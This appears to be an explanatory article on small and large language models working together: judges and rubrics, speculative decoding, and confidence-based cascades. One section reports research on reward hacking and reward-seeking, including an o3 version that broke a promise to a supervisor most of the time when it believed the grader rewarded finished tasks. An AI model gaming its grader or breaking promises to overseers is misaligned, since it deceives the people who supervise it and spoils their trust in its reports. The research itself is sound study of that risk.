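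Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured its shape in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). A reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human raters. They trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels, and then trained a language model against each of these. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained model and its starting point, the real gain in quality followed

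$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d),$$

which peaks at $\ln d = a/b - 1$. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, the peak comes at $d \approx 2.7$ with a gain of 1.36, and by $d \approx 7.4$ the whole gain has gone. Larger reward models behaved as though $b$ were smaller. With $b = 0.4$ the peak moves out to $d \approx 4.5$ and the gain rises to 1.79. So in that experiment size did delay the decline, and it raised the peak too, but the curve still turned down.

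Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar curve with language models as judges. They tested the student models trained for medicine on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics that was not used in training. The weaker judge's student peaked at 0.293 after 200 training steps. By step 450 it had lost a quarter of its gain, and the weaker judge's own scores did not reveal the decline. The stronger judge's student was still improving at the last measurement, when it scored 0.316. These results are consistent with a better judge delaying the peak, but the researchers did only one run per setting, and they did not train the second student long enough to show where it would peak.

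They also measured the share of the student's newly earned credits that the whole panel rejected. With the weaker judge in medicine, this share rose from 39% early in training to 65%. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The share can rise even if the student isn't getting better at exploiting the judge, because when real progress stops, an unreliable judge still awards a few new credits by mistake, and these make up more of the total. The fall on HealthBench is better evidence of harm. Making the student bigger did not help. With 14 and 32 billion parameters, the share again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

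Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions, but the weaker judge made them about seven times as often. They counted a criterion as met when the answer met it only partly, only implied what was required, or was merely on the right topic.

### What a better judge cannot fix

A judge can apply a rubric perfectly and still reward bad answers if the rubric leaves something out. Mahmoud and colleagues asked their panel to compare the medical model trained on the stronger judge's verdicts with the same model before training. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it did not.

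Training raised completeness by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale, but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The likely cause is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, while under 9% depended on the answer being true or leaving something out. It is easy to list the facts that a good answer about chest pain should mention, but close to impossible to list all the ways it could mislead. The evidence for this explanation is only correlational, because the researchers did not retrain the student with a more balanced rubric.

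This also weakens the HealthBench result a little. HealthBench uses rubrics too, and about three quarters of its weight rewards responses for including something, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean that patients would be better served. The stronger judge still did less damage. In the comparison without a rubric, overall quality fell by 0.95 points in medicine and 0.31 in science with the stronger judge, and by 2.26 and 1.65 with the weaker one.

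Several partial remedies exist. Developers can average several reward models, but *CARE* (2026) points out that reward models trained on the same data share errors that averaging cannot remove. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a method called Rubric Dropout, which leaves out a random selection of criteria at every step so that the rubric keeps changing as the student trains. *RubricArmor*'s own method tries to repair the rubric before training begins. That seems the better first step when the rubric is at fault, though developers can only repair omissions that somebody finds.

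The simplest remedy is to stop training in time, and Mahmoud and colleagues found a way to tell when to stop without using a panel. They had the student answer with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less likely those answers were without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the student comes to behave as if it always had the rubric. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. It cannot detect a bad rubric, however, since a student that has fully absorbed one also shows a small gap.

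### Does the judge have to be large?

Cost gives developers a reason to use small judges. If the furniture shop trains on 10,000 prompts, with eight replies to each and five passes through the data, it needs 400,000 verdicts. Fable would cost $7,800 at the earlier rate of about $19,500 per million checks, while Haiku would cost about $100. Even the larger sum may be reasonable for a single training run, but a developer who trains many versions would pay it for each one.

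Mahmoud and colleagues compared five possible judges with the panel before choosing two. "Wrongly credited" in the table is the share of all verdicts in which the judge accepted a criterion and the panel did not.

| Judge | Agreement, medicine | Wrongly credited, medicine | Agreement, science | Wrongly credited, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 4.4% | 93.0% | 4.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 92.1% | 5.5% |
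| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4% | 5.0% | 90.8% | 5.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 75.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 67.5% | 31.0% |

Size is a poor guide to grading accuracy here. The 20-billion-parameter model does almost as well as the 120-billion one, while the 30-billion one wrongly accepts more than a third of all criteria. Wrongly accepting a criterion is probably worse for training than wrongly rejecting one, because rewarding a bad answer teaches the student to write more like it, while failing to reward a good answer loses a chance to learn.

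*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) is the broadest test of small judges. It used 16 open models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, to mark answers to questions in mathematics, science and general reasoning. Each configuration produced 64,824 verdicts. Microsoft's Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, was right 89.55% of the time, and a 3.8-billion-parameter model from the same family was right 88.22% of the time. The smallest model, a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3, was right 67.9% of the time when it had to answer at once and 76.4% when it could reason first.

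The study concludes that reliable evaluation does not require large proprietary models, but its results support a narrower claim. Every judge was given the correct answer, so it mainly had to check whether two answers matched, and the study included no large proprietary judge for comparison. The judges' accuracy scores are also less impressive than they look. On GSM8K, one of the mathematics tests, the two models that wrote the answers were right 95% and 82% of the time, so a judge that approved everything would have scored about 89%. Overall accuracy also does not show how many of a judge's errors were wrong answers accepted and how many were correct answers rejected, which a developer would want to know before using the judge for training.

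The ranking changed when the judges had no correct answer to match against and instead rated whole conversations from 1 to 5. Phi-4 dropped to ninth place, and its ratings had a correlation of only 0.21 with those of two much larger models (1 would mean identical rankings). A version of Phi-4 trained to reason at length came first, with a correlation of 0.57. So how much a judge reasons can matter more than its size, at least for open-ended ratings. Extra reasoning often made no difference or slightly hurt performance on mathematics, but it raised the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3's score from 71% to 95% on a test of working out what a pronoun refers to.

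The accuracy of some small judges also depended heavily on their instructions. An instruction to be lenient cut the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 by ten points but barely changed that of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3. A company that rewrites its principles every month would have to retest a judge like Llama each time.

A specially trained small judge may be the best choice for a narrow standard that rarely changes. OpenAI's small policy classifiers, for example, beat larger general models at the task they were trained for. Judging a refund reply is only partly a narrow task. A small judge with the policy in its prompt should do well at checking whether the stated refund period matches the policy, but judging whether the reply treats an upset customer decently is much more like rating a conversation.

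### Students that aim at the grader

A student can exploit the judge's errors without any notion of a judge, but a capable one may also work out that something is grading it and try to score well with it. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes reward-hacking from reward-seeking. Reward-hacking means earning a high reward through behaviour the designers did not intend. For example, a program in a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting points, though it had no concept of a grader. Reward-seeking means reasoning about what will score well and acting on it. A model that considers faking its test results, decides that the grader would notice, and then does the work honestly is seeking reward without hacking it.

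A reward-seeker of that sort is hard to detect, because it behaves well whenever the grader rewards good behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell the difference by changing what the model believes. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents (memos, articles, training manuals) in which the grader rewards one behaviour and the company's leadership wants the opposite. A second copy got documents with the roles reversed. If $R$ is how often a copy shows behaviour $f$, the measure is

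$$R(\text{grader wants } f,\ \text{leaders don't}) - R(\text{leaders want } f,\ \text{grader doesn't}).$$

The result is negative if a model follows its developers and positive if it follows the grader. What the developers want must conflict with what the grader rewards, because otherwise a well-meaning model might assume that its users want whatever the grader rewards.

The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They began with harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks, and tested conflicts between the grader and users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against all three. Their choices changed little in conflicts that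 did not involve the grader, so they had not simply become more obedient to everybody. The trend was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

The most worrying result is that the model's honesty seems to have depended on what it believed the grader rewarded. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, and then could finish its task only by using it. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finished tasks and the leadership wanted honesty, and 9% of the time when those beliefs were reversed. For an early version the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Before it saw any documents, the late version broke its promise about as often as it did when it believed that the grader rewarded finished tasks, so it was the belief that the grader rewards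 honesty that changed its behaviour.

The grader in these documents was an automated code grader, not a large model with written principles, and o3 is not a small model. An AI judge creates the same incentive, but the size of the effect in a small student remains an open question. The effect varies between models. On one of the style choices, the unmodified GPT-OSS-120B sided with the grader by 33 points and Kimi K2.5 by only 2. After training that taught them to cheat on tests, those figures rose to 86 and 15. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no effect. Olmo presumably went through much less reinforcement learning than o3.

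Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common. One such pressure may be how varied the training is. In an earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, more varied training made reward-seeking more likely to emerge. With enough variety, it became dominant by the end of training even when it started out very rare.

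Suppose training gives 10,000 rewards in total. If they all come from refund chats, a model can earn all 10,000 through a habit that only works in refund chats, or by working out what the grader rewards. If they come equally from 100 kinds of task, the refund habit can earn it at most 100, while working out what the grader rewards can still earn it all 10,000. Developers normally add variety so that a model learns the general skill instead of tricks for particular tasks, but on this account the same variety also favours attention to the grader. Training a small model only on refund replies should put little of this pressure on it. But if its developer started from a general assistant that had already been through broad reinforcement learning, the model may already attend to the grader before the shop's judge scores any of its replies.

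## Speculative decoding: a large model checks every token before release

Speculative decoding uses the large model while the customer waits, unlike the training methods described so far, which use it before deployment. A small model (the drafter) writes the next few tokens, and the large model (the target) scores them before the system releases any. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias introduced the method at Google in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (2022). Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues described DeepMind's version a few months later in *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling* (2023).

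Speculative decoding is meant to generate text faster. Every possible reply is mathematically guaranteed to be exactly as likely as if the large model had written alone.

### Why checking is faster than writing

A large model reads all its parameters from memory for each token it writes, which can mean about a terabyte of data per word. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias explain in *Looking back at speculative decoding* (2024) that modern chips can do hundreds of operations for every byte they read, while a language model needs only a few. Most of the chip's computing power therefore sits idle. Scoring five tokens in one pass takes little longer than writing one, because the model reads its parameters only once either way.

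The method also relies on many tokens being easy to predict. In "The square root of 7 is 2.646", a small model can copy the "7" from the question, and only "2.646" is hard to predict.

One round goes like this:

1. The drafter writes $k$ tokens, and the software records the probability $q$ that it gave to each.
2. The large model reads the whole draft in one pass. This gives its own probability $p$ for each drafted token, and its full list of probabilities for the token after the draft.
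3. Working from left to right, the software accepts each token with probability $\min(1, p/q)$.
4. At the first rejection, it throws away that token and the rest of the draft. It draws a replacement from the positive part of $p - q$, scaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.
5. If it accepts the whole draft, it draws one extra token from the large model's list.

Each round therefore produces between one and $k+1$ tokens.

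### Why the output matches the large model's

Suppose the reply so far is "Your refund will arrive within", and the next word can only be "ten" or "two". The large model gives "ten" a probability of 90% and "two" 10%. The small model gives them 60% and 40%.

The drafter writes "ten" 60% of the time, and the software always accepts it because its probability is higher under the large model than under the drafter. The drafter writes "two" the other 40% of the time, and the software accepts it with probability $0.10/0.40 = 25\%$, so an accepted "two" occurs in 10% of all cases and a rejected one in 30%. The software always replaces a rejected "two" with "ten", the only word with a higher probability under the large model than under the drafter. In total, "ten" appears $60\% + 30\% = 90\%$ of the time and "two" 10%, exactly matching the large model's probabilities.

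The same argument works for any vocabulary. Let $\beta = \sum_x \min(p(x), q(x))$ be the overall chance of acceptance, here 70%. The positive part of $p - q$ equals $p - \min(p,q)$ and adds up to $1 - \beta$, so

$$P(x) = \min(p(x), q(x)) + (1-\beta)\,\frac{p(x) - \min(p(x), q(x))}{1-\beta} = p(x).$$

A simpler rule would have the large model sample its own token and accept the draft only if the two match. This also preserves the large model's probabilities, but it rejects drafts unnecessarily. If both models gave the same 100 tokens equal probability, their samples would match once in 100 tries on average, whereas the rule above would accept every draft.

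### How many tokens each pass yields

If the software accepts each drafted token with the same probability $a$, independently of the others, the expected number of tokens per pass of the large model is

$$1 + a + a^2 + \dots + a^k = \frac{1-a^{k+1}}{1-a}.$$

The term $a^i$ is the chance that the large model accepts all of the first $i$ drafted tokens. With $a = 0.8$ and $k = 4$, the sum is $1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + 0.4096 \approx 3.36$ tokens per pass, compared with one in ordinary decoding. Drafting eight tokens instead of four raises it only to 4.33, because the large model seldom accepts the later ones.

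The independence assumption is a simplification, since easy and hard tokens come in runs. *Speculative Decoding* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that acceptance varied within a single answer, between requests and between kinds of task.

Drafting also takes time. If each drafter step takes a fraction $c$ of the time of one large-model pass, the speed-up is the number of tokens per pass divided by $1 + kc$. In Liu and colleagues' tests, $c$ was about 12.5% when a 1-billion-parameter model drafted for a 70-billion one, and about 37.5% when a 0.6-billion model drafted for an 8-billion one. With $a = 0.8$ and $k = 4$, the 3.36 tokens per pass would give speed-ups of about 2.2 and 1.3. So a drafter can be too large for its target even if the software accepts most of its tokens.

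The large model does more arithmetic than it would alone because it processes five positions to produce 3.36 tokens. The furniture shop would get the large model's replies sooner but would still have to run the large model for every reply.

### What the guarantee covers

The small model is there to speed up generation, and customers receive text with the same distribution as if the large model had written it alone. This guarantee holds for any drafter, even one that picks words at random. If a drafter had inherited a preference for owls from its teacher, the large model's rejections of its extra owl references would slow the system down, but customers would not read about owls more often.

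The drafter doesn't have to be a language model. Liu and colleagues tested a method that copies earlier phrases from the text. It was usually the least effective, but it beat some trained drafters at editing code, where much of the output repeats the input. Many current drafters are small add-ons that use the large model's internal activations and can't run without it. Google attached one to the finished model on its Pixel phones and trained only the add-on. Cohen and Ramanovich point out that this leaves the main model's abilities and safety training unchanged (*Accelerating Gemini Nano models on Pixel with frozen Multi-Token Prediction*, 2026).

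Speculative decoding guarantees agreement with the large model but doesn't guarantee that the output is true. In the example, the shop's policy is ten days, and the customer still reads "two" 10% of the time because the large model would have written it that often. A verifier that compared the finished reply with the policy could catch this error. Speculative decoding checks the draft only against the large model's probabilities, so when both models favour the same wrong word, the draft is accepted without delay.

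In practice, rounding errors in the hardware can also break the match. Liu and colleagues found that speculative decoding sometimes produced different outputs from ordinary decoding, even when the models always picked their most likely token. But they saw similar variation without speculative decoding. One 8-billion-parameter model's average answer length ranged from 674 to 737 tokens, depending on how many requests the chip was handling at once.

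### Speed-ups in 2026

The method is widely used. *A New Era of Discovery* (Matias, 2026) credits techniques built on it for the speed of Gemini 3.5 Flash, and Google's *Accelerating Gemma 4* advertises speed-ups of up to three times for the company's open models.

Typical gains are smaller, especially on busy servers. A server processes many requests together in a batch, and a large batch leaves the chip little idle capacity for checking drafts. Liu and colleagues measured this in vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. On school mathematics problems, an add-on drafter made an 8-billion-parameter model 1.73 times faster with one request at a time, but only 1.21 times faster with a batch of 128. Abramovich, Ashkenazi and colleagues (2026) note in *SPEED-Bench* that large batches can make speculative decoding slower than ordinary decoding.

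An average speed-up can also hide delays for individual customers. Every customer in a batch, even one whose own drafts mostly fail, waits while the large model checks the whole batch's drafts. *Cadence* (Kozyrakis, 2026) reports that in a heavily loaded test with a 32-billion-parameter model, one common program's default settings made 31.4% of requests slower than ordinary decoding. A controller that limits the delay to each request cut that share to 0.53%, and total output was 1.3 times that of ordinary decoding.

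### Accepting harmless differences

Strict checking rejects many good drafts. Narasimhan and Menon (2025), in *Speculative cascades*, give the example of the question "Who is Buzz Aldrin?" The small model starts its answer with "Buzz", but the large one would start with "Edwin", so under simple matching the system discards an accurate draft at the first word.

Relaxed rules accept more of these drafts. *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* (2026) derives the probabilities that several of these rules actually produce. The table applies its formulas to the refund example, in which the large model gives "two" a probability of 10% and the small model gives it 40%.

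| Rule | Chance of accepting a drafted "two" | How often the customer reads "two" |
|---|---|---|
| Strict: accept with probability $\min(1, p/q)$ | 25% | 10% |
| Lenient: treat $p$ as twice as large when accepting | 50% | 20% |
| Blended: aim for the average of $p$ and $q$ | 62.5% | 25% |
| Approved list: accept any word with at least a tenth of the top word's $p$ | 100% | 40% |

With the approved list, the large model determines which words are allowed, and the small model's probabilities determine the choice among them. That is fine for "Buzz" and "Edwin", which differ only in style. But "two" is also on the list, and the probabilities alone don't show that choosing it would make a false promise. Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM software offers a similar cut-off, according to *When Is a Draft Accepted?* (2026).

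Relaxed checking does more harm on harder tasks. *Revisiting Lossy Verification* compared an approved-list rule with the large model choosing from the same list by itself. Accuracy under the rule was 0.38 percentage points lower on school word problems and 6.67 points lower on AIME, the equivalent of two problems in 30. Testing only on easy problems therefore understates the harm.

The lenient rule did better because it caps how often each word can appear. However high a probability the small model gives a word, it can appear at most twice as often as the large model would use it, or whatever multiple the developer chooses. On a programming test, adding this kind of cap to a blended rule kept the success rate at about 75%, roughly the level of strict checking, while without the cap it fell as low as 50%. The capped version produced about 5.5 tokens per pass at every setting and the uncapped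 one up to 9, so most of the extra speed came from words to which the large model gave a low probability.

Relaxed checking may not even make generation faster. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptance Is Not Speed*, tested five relaxed rules with 12 pairs of models on six sets of tasks. At the loosest settings, the software accepted 1.34 times as many drafted tokens per round on average, but the answers were 1.54 times as long. The large model made 10% more passes on average than with strict checking, although in the median case it made 7% fewer. Accuracy fell by at least two points in 198 of the 300 combinations with a graded answer. Much of the extra text was reasoning that continued after the model had found the answer, or that used up the token limit before it gave one, similar to what the smallest Qwen3 students produced after distillation.

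In that study, one approved-list rule cut passes by 14% with an average loss of only half a point. The comparison probably makes the rule look better than it is, because the large model it was compared with could choose any word, however unlikely. *Revisiting Lossy Verification* found that excluding unlikely words improves accuracy by itself, and that improvement may hide some of the harm from the small model's choices.

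### Calling the large model only where the paths divide

*R2R* (Fu, Ge and colleagues, 2025) presents Roads to Rome, a method in which the large model no longer checks every token. The small model writes, and after each token a separate router decides whether the large model should replace that token. The principle is the same as passing a whole case to a larger model, but the handover lasts for a single token.

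The researchers used two DeepSeek models, with 1.5 and 32 billion parameters. On 7.6 million tokens written by the large model, the small one would have chosen a different next token only 11% of the time. To find out which differences mattered, they had the large model finish the sentence from each alternative, and a third model compared the two versions. Some differences, such as "let's" instead of "let us", did not affect the reasoning. Differences at about 5% of all tokens changed the course of the reasoning, ranging from 2.8% in mathematics to 9.7% in general question answering.

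They then trained a 56-million-parameter router to predict these tokens from the small model's output alone. The table gives averages across mathematics, programming and science tests.

| System | Accuracy | Parameters used per token (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 10% | 1.5 |
| Best router for whole questions | 31% | 14.3 |
| A 14-billion-parameter model alone | 43% | 14 |
| Roads to Rome | 46% | 5.6 |
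| Large model alone | 50% | 32 |

The large model wrote 11% to 15% of the tokens. On AIME, the system produced text 2.8 times as fast as the large model alone, compared with about 2.4 times for the better of two speculative decoding methods. Its answers were longer than the large model's, so the average time per answer fell by a smaller factor of 2.3, from 498 seconds to 218. These tests ran one request at a time, and the models always chose the most likely token.

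The method gains speed but loses the guarantee. If the large model finished the whole answer from each alternative and a perfect judge compared the results, the mixed text would be provably as good as the large model's own. But the trained router only approximates a judgement about single sentences, not whole answers, and the large model cannot reject a token that the router lets through. More than 85% of the text therefore reaches the user as the small model wrote it.

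The router also relies heavily on the small model's uncertainty, which was on average nearly four times as high at the tokens that changed the reasoning. It can therefore miss errors that the small model makes confidently.

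## Educational scoring: a small model passes its doubtful cases to a large one

In a cascade, the small model passes whole cases to the large one, rather than single tokens. The small model handles every case first. If its confidence falls below a set threshold, the large model handles the case again and its answer replaces the small model's. Otherwise, the small model's answer is final and the large model doesn't run.

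In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, Burleigh (2026) tested this at Khan Academy, an American education non-profit, with pairs of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models scored conversations with students, and Burleigh compared their scores with those of human experts.

### Scoring conversations about mathematics

In these high-school tests, a student solves a problem and a chatbot then asks about the reasoning. A scorer reads the conversation and decides whether the student has met a criterion, such as understanding why a step works. The data covered 1,200 conversations about four problems. Each problem had one or two criteria, giving 2,100 yes-or-no decisions in total. Three experts judged each one, and Burleigh treated the majority view as correct. The experts were unanimous on 90% of the decisions.

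Each small model wrote a reason of at most 25 words, then its decision, then a number from 0 to 100 for the probability that the decision was correct. This order makes the model commit to a decision before rating its confidence in it. Asking for a number costs almost nothing and works with any provider, including those, such as Anthropic, that do not give customers their models' token probabilities.

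Only the large models reasoned at length. Both the large and small models independently scored all 2,100 decisions in the real student data, so the large model never saw the small one's answer. Burleigh then used these scores to simulate a cascade at every threshold from 1% to 99%.

Plain accuracy would be misleading here. The experts judged the criterion unmet in 75% of decisions, so a scorer that always answered "not met" would be right 75% of the time. Burleigh therefore used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

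$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is how often the model and the experts agree, and $p_e$ is how often they would agree if each answered "met" at random at its usual rate. If both say "met" 25% of the time, $p_e = 0.25^2 + 0.75^2 = 0.625$. Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed with the experts on 91.7% of decisions, which gives a kappa of about 0.78, while the scorer that always answers "not met" has a kappa of zero.

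### How close the cascades came

For each pair, Burleigh chose the cheapest threshold that kept kappa within 0.02 of the large model's. No threshold did this for the Gemini pair, so Burleigh used the one with the highest kappa. The cascade costs in the table follow from the models' costs and the escalation rates.

| Small and large model | Kappa, small alone | Kappa, cascade | Kappa, large alone | Escalated | Cost per 1,000 decisions, small / cascade / large |
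|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 | 0.783 | 0.802 | 0.819 | 7% | $1.64 / $2.27 / $9.49 |
| GPT-5.4 nano, GPT-5.4 | 0.677 | 0.763 | 0.770 | 47% | $0.30 / $3.54 / $6.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Pro | 0.740 | 0.783 | 0.810 | 13% | $0.39 / $1.09 / $5.59 |

The cascades cost 76%, 49% and 81% less than using the large model throughout. They were also faster. The median Claude decision took 2.1 seconds instead of 5.3, although an escalated case has to go through both models in turn.

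The Gemini cascade was measurably worse than its large model, but the Claude and GPT cascades were not. The evidence that the Claude cascade matches its large model is weak, because the margin of error includes a loss of up to 0.039, which is more than the gap between Haiku and Opus.

Burleigh concludes that the quality of the small model's confidence is the bottleneck. Burleigh measures this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct decision has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one (0.5 is chance). Haiku scored 0.857, GPT-5.4 nano 0.757 and Flash-Lite 0.678. Flash-Lite gave only three different confidence values, all close to 100, so a threshold could do little to separate its decisions.

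The cascades compare somewhat differently when measured by the share of the gap each one closed. Escalating a random share of cases would close roughly the same share of the gap. The Claude cascade closed 53% of its gap by escalating 7% of cases, Gemini 61% with 13%, and GPT 92% with 47%. Haiku's confidence was by far the most efficient signal, and Flash-Lite's was also far better than chance.

Burleigh attributes GPT's high escalation rate to underconfidence, because nano was right 88% of the time but its confidence averaged about 82%. But a lower threshold would cancel out uniform underconfidence. More likely, nano's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well than Haiku's did, and nano had a much larger gap to close.

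In the table, Haiku alone did at least as well as the GPT cascade at less than half the cost, so it may also be worth trying a better small model before building a cascade.

### When a case is worth escalating

Let $L_S$ and $L_L$ be the losses from the small and the large model's answers to a case $x$, and $c$ the extra cost of running the large model, in the same units. The system should escalate when

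$$E[L_S - L_L \mid x] > c,$$

that is, when the expected reduction in loss exceeds the extra cost. Suppose a wrong refund reply costs the furniture shop $5 in staff time and goodwill, and a reply from Fable costs 2.8 cents. Escalation pays whenever Fable is at least 0.56 percentage points more likely to be right. The threshold depends on the loss as well as the error rate, so a filter for harmful content, where a miss can be very costly, should escalate on much slighter doubts.

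The rule goes back to Chow's 1970 work on when a pattern-recognition system should refuse to classify an input. Refusing carries a fixed penalty, and the system should refuse when its chance of being wrong is higher than that penalty, measured as a fraction of the penalty for an error. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which the fraction is one fifth, so a system choosing between two labels should answer only if one is more than 80% likely. *Faster Cascades via Speculative Decoding* (2024) derives the same rule for a small language model that can defer to a large one for a fixed penalty.

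Chow's rule does not consider who handles the refused case. Later work on learning to defer does, including that of Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, who trained a model either to answer or to pass the case to an expert. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, proved the version for two models. If every error costs 1, the best policy is to escalate when

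$$P(\text{large model right} \mid x) - P(\text{small model right} \mid x) > c.$$

A confidence threshold uses only the second probability. That is enough if the large model is equally reliable on every case, but it can fail badly if the large model is a specialist. Suppose the shop's small model has 50% confidence in its answers to two questions, one about consumer law and one about where a parcel is. The large model is reliable on consumer law but has no access to the courier's records. The threshold treats the two cases alike, although only the legal question is worth paying to send to the large model.

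The average cost per case is

$$C = c_S + e\,c_L,$$

where $c_S$ and $c_L$ are the costs of the small and the large model and $e$ is the escalation rate. As an illustration, let the small model cost 1 unit and the large one 10. Escalating 7% of cases gives $1 + 0.07 \times 10 = 1.7$ units per case, and escalating 47% gives 5.7. Using the large model throughout costs 10, so this cascade saves money as long as it escalates fewer than 90% of cases.

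*Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) warns that a cascade is not automatically cheaper than the large model, because every escalated case incurs the cost of both models. If the large model costs only one and a half times as much as the small one, the saving disappears once a third of cases are escalated. In Burleigh's study, the large model cost from about 6 times as much as the small one (Claude) to 23 times as much (GPT), so the GPT cascade still halved the cost while escalating nearly half its cases. If the small model runs on hardware the operator already owns, such as a customer's phone, $c_S$ is close to zero. Ahuja (2026), in *A Feasibility Condition for Confidence-Gated Tiered LLM Inference*, shows that how much the cascade achieves then depends on the quality of the confidence signal rather than on cost.

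### Harder cases and better answers

According to Burleigh, escalation improves the scores only if the escalated cases really are harder for the small model and the large model does better on them than the small model does. The table gives kappa for each part of the data.

| Pair | Small model, cases it kept | Small model, escalated cases | Large model, escalated cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.831 | 0.211 | 0.471 |
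| GPT | 0.869 | 0.502 | 0.669 |
| Gemini | 0.828 | 0.250 | 0.513 |

Both conditions held for all three pairs. The small models' kappa was 0.37 to 0.62 lower on escalated cases, and the large models recovered 0.17 to 0.26 of that. But the large models were still much less reliable on these cases than the small ones were on the rest.

This is probably partly because some cases have no clear answer. Haiku's average confidence was 91% where the experts were unanimous and 83% where they split two to one. A larger model can't do much to settle how to score a student's explanation when three trained people disagree about it, and a school might prefer to send such cases to a teacher.

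The second condition is easy to overlook, because a small model's doubt shows only that the case is hard for the small model. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, point out that escalation helps most with questions of medium difficulty, because both models get the easy ones right and the hardest ones wrong. On a test about obscure people and things, neither of their models knew enough for escalation to help.

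Passing a question to the large model can also introduce an error. *Signed Rescue Routing* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. The larger model corrected the smaller one on 12.4% of questions and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one on 5.3%.

When the two models are about equally good, the choice of which cases to escalate hardly matters. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) describes a cascade for checking claims against source documents. The cascade was right 74.10% of the time at $2.92 per thousand claims, compared with 73.83% at $8.93 for the large model alone. On these 495 claims, however, escalating the cases the small model was least confident about was no better than escalating the same number at random.

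Cascades seem to help more generally. Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, compared the best pair from eight models with the best single model at each budget. Over five tests, the pairs scored 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points higher on average. Allowing a third model added at most 0.43 points and usually nothing. Bouchard's simulations suggest that a third model adds little because confidence scores partly reflect difficulty that all the models share, so later models also get many of the escalated questions wrong.

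### Errors the small model is sure of

An error made with high confidence never reaches the large model. Suppose the shop's small model gets 10% of replies wrong. Its low confidence catches 60% of those errors and also sends up 5% of its correct replies. In Ahuja's accounting, if $q$ is the small model's accuracy, $s$ the share of its errors that go up and $f$ the share of its correct answers that do, then

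$$e = s(1-q) + fq = 0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.05 \times 0.9 = 10.5\%.$$

The other $(1-s)(1-q) = 4\%$ of replies are wrong and go straight to customers, and even a perfect large model would not change that. Raising the threshold catches more errors only if the small model is less confident in them than in the correct replies around them. If it is 99% confident in both, the shop has to escalate all of them or none, and escalating all of them is close to using the large model throughout.

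Burleigh's figures show many such errors. Haiku was wrong on about 174 decisions, and the cascade escalated only 139, so at least 35 errors were left with Haiku even if every escalated decision was wrong. Judging by Haiku's kappa on the decisions it kept, the number left was probably over 100. Opus would not have corrected them all, since it made about 149 errors itself.

Other small models are worse. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Cacioli, April 2026) tested seven models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on 524 trivia questions. The models stated at least 95% confidence on 91.7% of their answers but got only 59% to 76% right. On their wrong answers, they stated at least 50% confidence about 95% to 100% of the time. These were older models, such as Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, tested with one simple prompt, and a better prompt might have improved the results.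 But *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found the same problem beyond trivia and that prompt, with average stated confidence 60 to 78 points above accuracy in a group of models that included Google's Gemma-3-4B.

A good result on one task is also weak evidence of a good result on another. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) tested Burleigh's three small models on MMLU, a collection of exam questions. Haiku's AUROC was 0.767, Flash-Lite's was 0.655 and GPT-5.4 nano's was only 0.582, though nano had reached 0.757 on the student conversations. A company therefore has to measure AUROC on its own cases, and again after any further training, because distillation can make a small model as confident as its teacher without making it as accurate.

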